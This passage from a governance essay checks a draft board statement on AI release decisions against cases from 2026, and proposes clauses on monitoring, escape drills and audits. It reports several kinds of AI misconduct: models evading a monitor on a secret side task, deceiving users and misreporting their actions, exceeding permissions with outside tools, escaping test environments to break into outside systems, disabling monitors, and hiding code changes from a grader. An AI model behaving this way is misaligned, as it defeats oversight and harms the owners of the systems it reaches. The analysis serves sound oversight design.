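| Cyberattacks | 100 multi-stage attack challenges, version 1, with safeguards off | 50 solved |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, version 1 | 50 succeed |
| Automated research | Index of general ability, version 1 | The score of the strongest approved model |
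| Acting outside instructions | 1,000 tasks for a model working as an agent, version 1 | 10 more failures than the previous model |

An approved model is one whose release the committee has voted for.

The draft combines two published proposals. Campos and colleagues want senior managers to decide under written go/no-go rules, with a quick way to escalate when the level of risk changes. The board would oversee these decisions, usually through an audit or risk committee. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic's board approve models above a set level of ability. The draft also has the board vote on the limits inside the go/no-go rules.

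The draft's limit of 50 attack challenges was set after Anthropic had published several models' scores on a test of this kind, so the four decisions can test the draft's wording but not its numbers.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5: a routine release

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents the model as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, released six days earlier. Because Sonnet 5.5's cyber ability is comparable to that of Opus 5, it was the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards like those on the company's strongest models. This makes it a less clear case for clause 2 than its description suggests.

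Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% of the challenges in Anthropic's test of multi-stage cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). If the test had 100 challenges, the 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5 would run from about 36% to 56%. The estimate is below the 50% limit but the upper end of the interval is above it, so clause 3 applies. Managers could have released the model with stronger cyber safeguards, as Anthropic did, and told the chair within a day.

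With 1,000 challenges, the upper end would have been about 49%, and clause 2 would have applied. So two careful managers would agree about the cyber result only because clause 5 requires the chief risk officer to set the number of attempts beforehand.

Two managers would probably disagree about behaviour, because the annex compares a model with "the previous model", which for Sonnet 5.5 could mean Opus 5.5, the previous release, or Sonnet 5, the previous Sonnet. Anthropic (2026) summarises several tests in which the choice matters. Under pressure to lie, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than Sonnet 5. When an automated monitor could not read its reasoning, it got away with a secret side task less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than Sonnet 5. On both tests, a manager using Opus 5.5 as the reference would record an improvement, while one using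 Sonnet 5 would record a decline. The annex should name the reference model and keep it for a year, so that small declines cannot add up.

Comparing published risk ratings would have added to the confusion. Anthropic rated alignment risk "low" for Sonnet 5.5 and "very low" for Sonnet 5, but it had raised its general estimate between the two ratings because of incidents during cybersecurity testing, so the difference does not show that the newer model behaves worse.

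The case also shows a mistake in clause 3, which calls for all the safeguards of the strongest approved model, whichever danger caused the report. Under that clause, Sonnet 5.5 would have needed the broader biology safeguards on Opus 5.5, which also block some legitimate research. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons and gave it the narrower biology safeguards of Opus 5. That seems right, so clause 3 should read "the safeguards of the strongest approved model against that danger".

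The draft also leaves out price and speed. Sonnet 5.5 costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5 and runs at least 30% faster. Thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* argues that a release below the frontier, such as Sonnet 5, has known risks, and that it would take a strange case for lower cost alone to be worrying. This is mostly persuasive for a single attempt. But a criminal who pays for thousands of attempts can make more of them when each is cheaper, and SaferAI's method used a guess at the number of attempts, among other guesses, to determine how strong the safeguards had to be. A cheap model could therefore need stronger safeguards than an expensive one with the same score.

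### GPT-6 Astra: a new threshold

Clause 4 applies to Astra from 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Releases to selected customers began on 3 September, so the committee would have had 27 days to prepare its vote. If the clause had applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, the committee would have had two days.

Two careful managers might disagree about whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI's framework describes a model that works without human intervention, while the company's September announcement describes one that can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs one hint from an expert in every attack meets the second description but arguably not the first. The managers would probably still agree that nobody could rule out that Astra had reached the threshold,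 which is all clause 4 requires. They might disagree about when the evidence became strong enough, but only by a few days, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had gathered its results over the few days before the announcement.

The draft gives the directors a vote on Astra but no standard for judging the safeguards. The annex allows 50 successes in 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, and that limit covers only biological and chemical weapons. The same limit would be too loose for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into hardened systems on its own would make each success far more damaging.

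Directors would have needed help to work out the right figure for Astra during the 27 days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. The committee could have asked those evaluators directly how much damage one successful attempt might do, and received their answer directly.

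Approval also creates a problem for later models, because Critical is the highest threshold. A stronger successor would still go over the limit of 50 challenges, but so would every other strong model, and the votes would become a habit. Clause 4 needs another sentence:

> Each approval states the highest score it covers and how many test attacks the safeguards must stop. A model that meets both limits needs no further vote on that danger.

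### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse behaviour below the thresholds

The limit on acting outside instructions would have mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. If that came to more than 10 extra failures in 1,000 tasks, clause 4 would have required a vote. OpenAI's executives decided against the release themselves, which the draft lets them do without consulting anyone, so the committee would have met only if they had wanted to go ahead.

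The managers would agree on the reference model, since GPT-6.1 followed GPT-6, but they might count the failures differently. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when this was unsafe. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a website, and the agent opens an account with an outside hosting service. One manager might see that as initiative, while another would say the agent exceeded the user's permission. The annex therefore has to require staff to list the permitted actions for each task before any model attempts it.

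Chance affects the count too. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of failing any given task. The difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the newer model would exceed its limit without the margin only about one time in 100. With the margin, it would trigger a report more than a third of the time. That rate is tolerable if a report is one page, but would be a nuisance if reports delayed launches. The draft should therefore require stricter safeguards only for the first three dangers, because it is unclear what extra safeguards would suit a model that may be no worse than the last one.

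GPT-6.1 was also better at finishing difficult tasks than earlier models, which had a problem with "laziness", or stopping too soon. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off". The draft doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that asked permission at every step would pass easily but annoy its users. The board can probably leave usefulness out, since customers and product managers will complain about an overly cautious model anyway.

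A count under the draft would also have included the known obstacles that GPT-6.2, the version OpenAI released, left out of its reports. The directors might then have had to vote on that model too, and they would have had the same measure for the rejected and released versions.

### Hugging Face: harm before any release

The draft fails completely when applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 take effect only when managers want to release a model, and clause 7 covers only models on sale. Two careful managers would both have concluded that they had nothing to report, so a rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule.

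Campos and colleagues anticipated this problem. They contrast AI with aircraft, whose risks mostly begin when they start flying, and argue that a loss of control could happen during training. They want developers to test a model's abilities and safeguards repeatedly, both throughout training and after release. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a review before a model is used inside the company, and covers isolation during training and testing.

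A clause for this stage cannot rely on a capability score, because staff may not have one yet. It can use an event that people can recognise without a benchmark:

> This statement applies from the first time a model can run code, whether in training, testing or internal use. If a model contacts an outside system without permission, staff stop the run within one hour. They tell the committee's chair and the owner of that system within 24 hours. Only the chair may allow the run to restart. At least once a month, people outside the project try to reach the internet from each test environment. They also stage a harmless escape and check that the monitor raises an alert.

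The one-hour deadline looks achievable. OpenAI's improved monitoring should flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and the company can stop a research workload in under a minute.

Under this clause, the July test would have been a breach as soon as the models reached the internet, before they got into Hugging Face. Whether staff would have stopped them in time depends on the monitor. Asianet also reports that investigators later found models using similar methods to reach systems of the United Nations and the Australian government. The staged escapes are there because a deadline is useless if nobody notices the event. They would also reveal whether an agent had switched off the monitor, as California says OpenAI's internal agents did.

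The monthly attempts to reach the internet would help less. The models in July used a previously unknown software flaw, which the testers would probably have missed. The testers would have had a better chance of finding the faulty network setting that a model exploited in September.

The new clause would stop an expensive training run even if the model had only looked up one public web page. The chair can restart the run the same day if the contact was harmless. An exception for harmless contacts would avoid the interruption, but the people running the project would then decide what was harmless.

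The first sentence also changes the result for Astra. Clause 4 would apply during development, so the committee would have voted in August on whether work could continue and under what controls. Under the draft, OpenAI's managers would have made that decision alone.

The clause would still not cover some bad behaviour in training. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated system that graded its work. This would not count as a breach because nothing left the environment. Stopping a run every time a model cheats would make training almost impossible, but the chair could receive a monthly count of such cases and ask about any sharp rise.

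### Managers who satisfy the letter

Precise criteria may encourage managers to improve the number instead of reducing the danger. Archegos did something similar at Credit Suisse when it improved its figures with bets that gave little protection against its main risk. Under the draft, a developer could release a model that solves 49 challenges, then a month later sell tools that raise the score to 60.

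Clause 7 covers that example if staff repeat the test when they add the tools, because the model on sale would then be over the limit. The draft should therefore require a new test whenever a model gets new tools. Another case is harder to judge. According to thezvi's post *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks, and Opus 5 could not chain exploits together as Mythos 5 could. A manager who did this to stay under a limit would reduce the danger as well as the score, which is the purpose of a limit. But the manager could also lower the score by testing the model with poor instructions, which would leave it just as dangerous.

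A board can look for the second kind of change by having only the outside auditor hold a separate set of 100 challenges. If a model scores over 15 points higher on the auditor's set than on the staff's, the committee investigates. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50.

The board could also add a sentence requiring managers to report, under clause 3, any release that meets every limit but would surprise the directors. Managers would sometimes disagree about what counts as a surprise, but a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary report, so the vagueness does less harm than it would in a rule that stops a launch.

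The objection also applies to the alternative, which is to rely on judgement. thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", so that the company judges this danger on impressions. People working to a launch date can influence an impression more easily than a score, and an auditor has less to check afterwards. Campos and colleagues point out that staff at each level of management have reasons to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small part of what they need to know. A summary of a judgement can become slightly more reassuring at every level, whereas a score, even one from a lenient test, should reach the board unchanged.

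The objection is strongest for biological weapons. The draft limits how many of 1,000 attempts can get past the safeguards, and a team could become very good at stopping those attempts while a patient attacker found another way through. No quick test tracks the danger well enough to fix this. For biology, the description in clause 4 gives more protection than the number in the annex, and the board would have to accept that managers' judgement matters more there.

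Managers can also undo a precaution that nobody required. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, which it would keep while it tried to make its filters block fewer honest requests. The company was right to start with the wider margin. But unless the annex also records a minimum for cyber safeguards, managers can narrow the margin without telling the board or breaching any limit.

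### Directors who sign what managers wrote

The other objection is that directors without technical knowledge would only approve what their managers proposed. Most directors cannot say whether 50 is the right limit for a set of attack challenges. The executives who propose it know much more and have a product to sell, and a board vote could make the executives' choice look more independent than it was.

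Campos and colleagues partly address this by proposing outside auditors and an independent risk officer, whose department would also prepare the board's information. They warn that without regular independent checks, a company's risk management can become "purely performative". This gives directors better advice, but somebody still has to turn that advice into a question they can answer.

One way to do that is to show the directors how each possible limit would have affected recent releases. The table uses Anthropic's published scores on multi-stage cyber operations and assumes 100 challenges.

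| Limit | Haiku 5.5 (3.3%) | Sonnet 5.5 (46.1%) | Opus 5.5 (67.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 solved | Managers proceed | Board decides | Board decides |
| 50 solved | Managers proceed | Managers proceed and report | Board decides |
| 70 solved | Managers proceed | Managers proceed | Managers proceed and report |

A director who knows nothing about hacking can see that a limit of 70 would have let the company's strongest general model of September go on sale without a vote, and can ask why management prefers that limit. A bank director can ask the same kind of question about a loan ceiling.

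Directors might use the table to choose the limit that gives them a comfortable number of meetings, rather than one based on risk. The technical adviser should therefore add to each row a description of what a model at that score has done, such as which kinds of network it broke into and how much help it needed. A committee that can't get these descriptions should choose the lowest limit, because it wouldn't know what the others allow.

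Directors can still approve a bad number after a good discussion, as bank directors can. But they would at least be voting on a specific number, recorded beside the alternatives they rejected, and six months later they would see which releases had come to them because of it.
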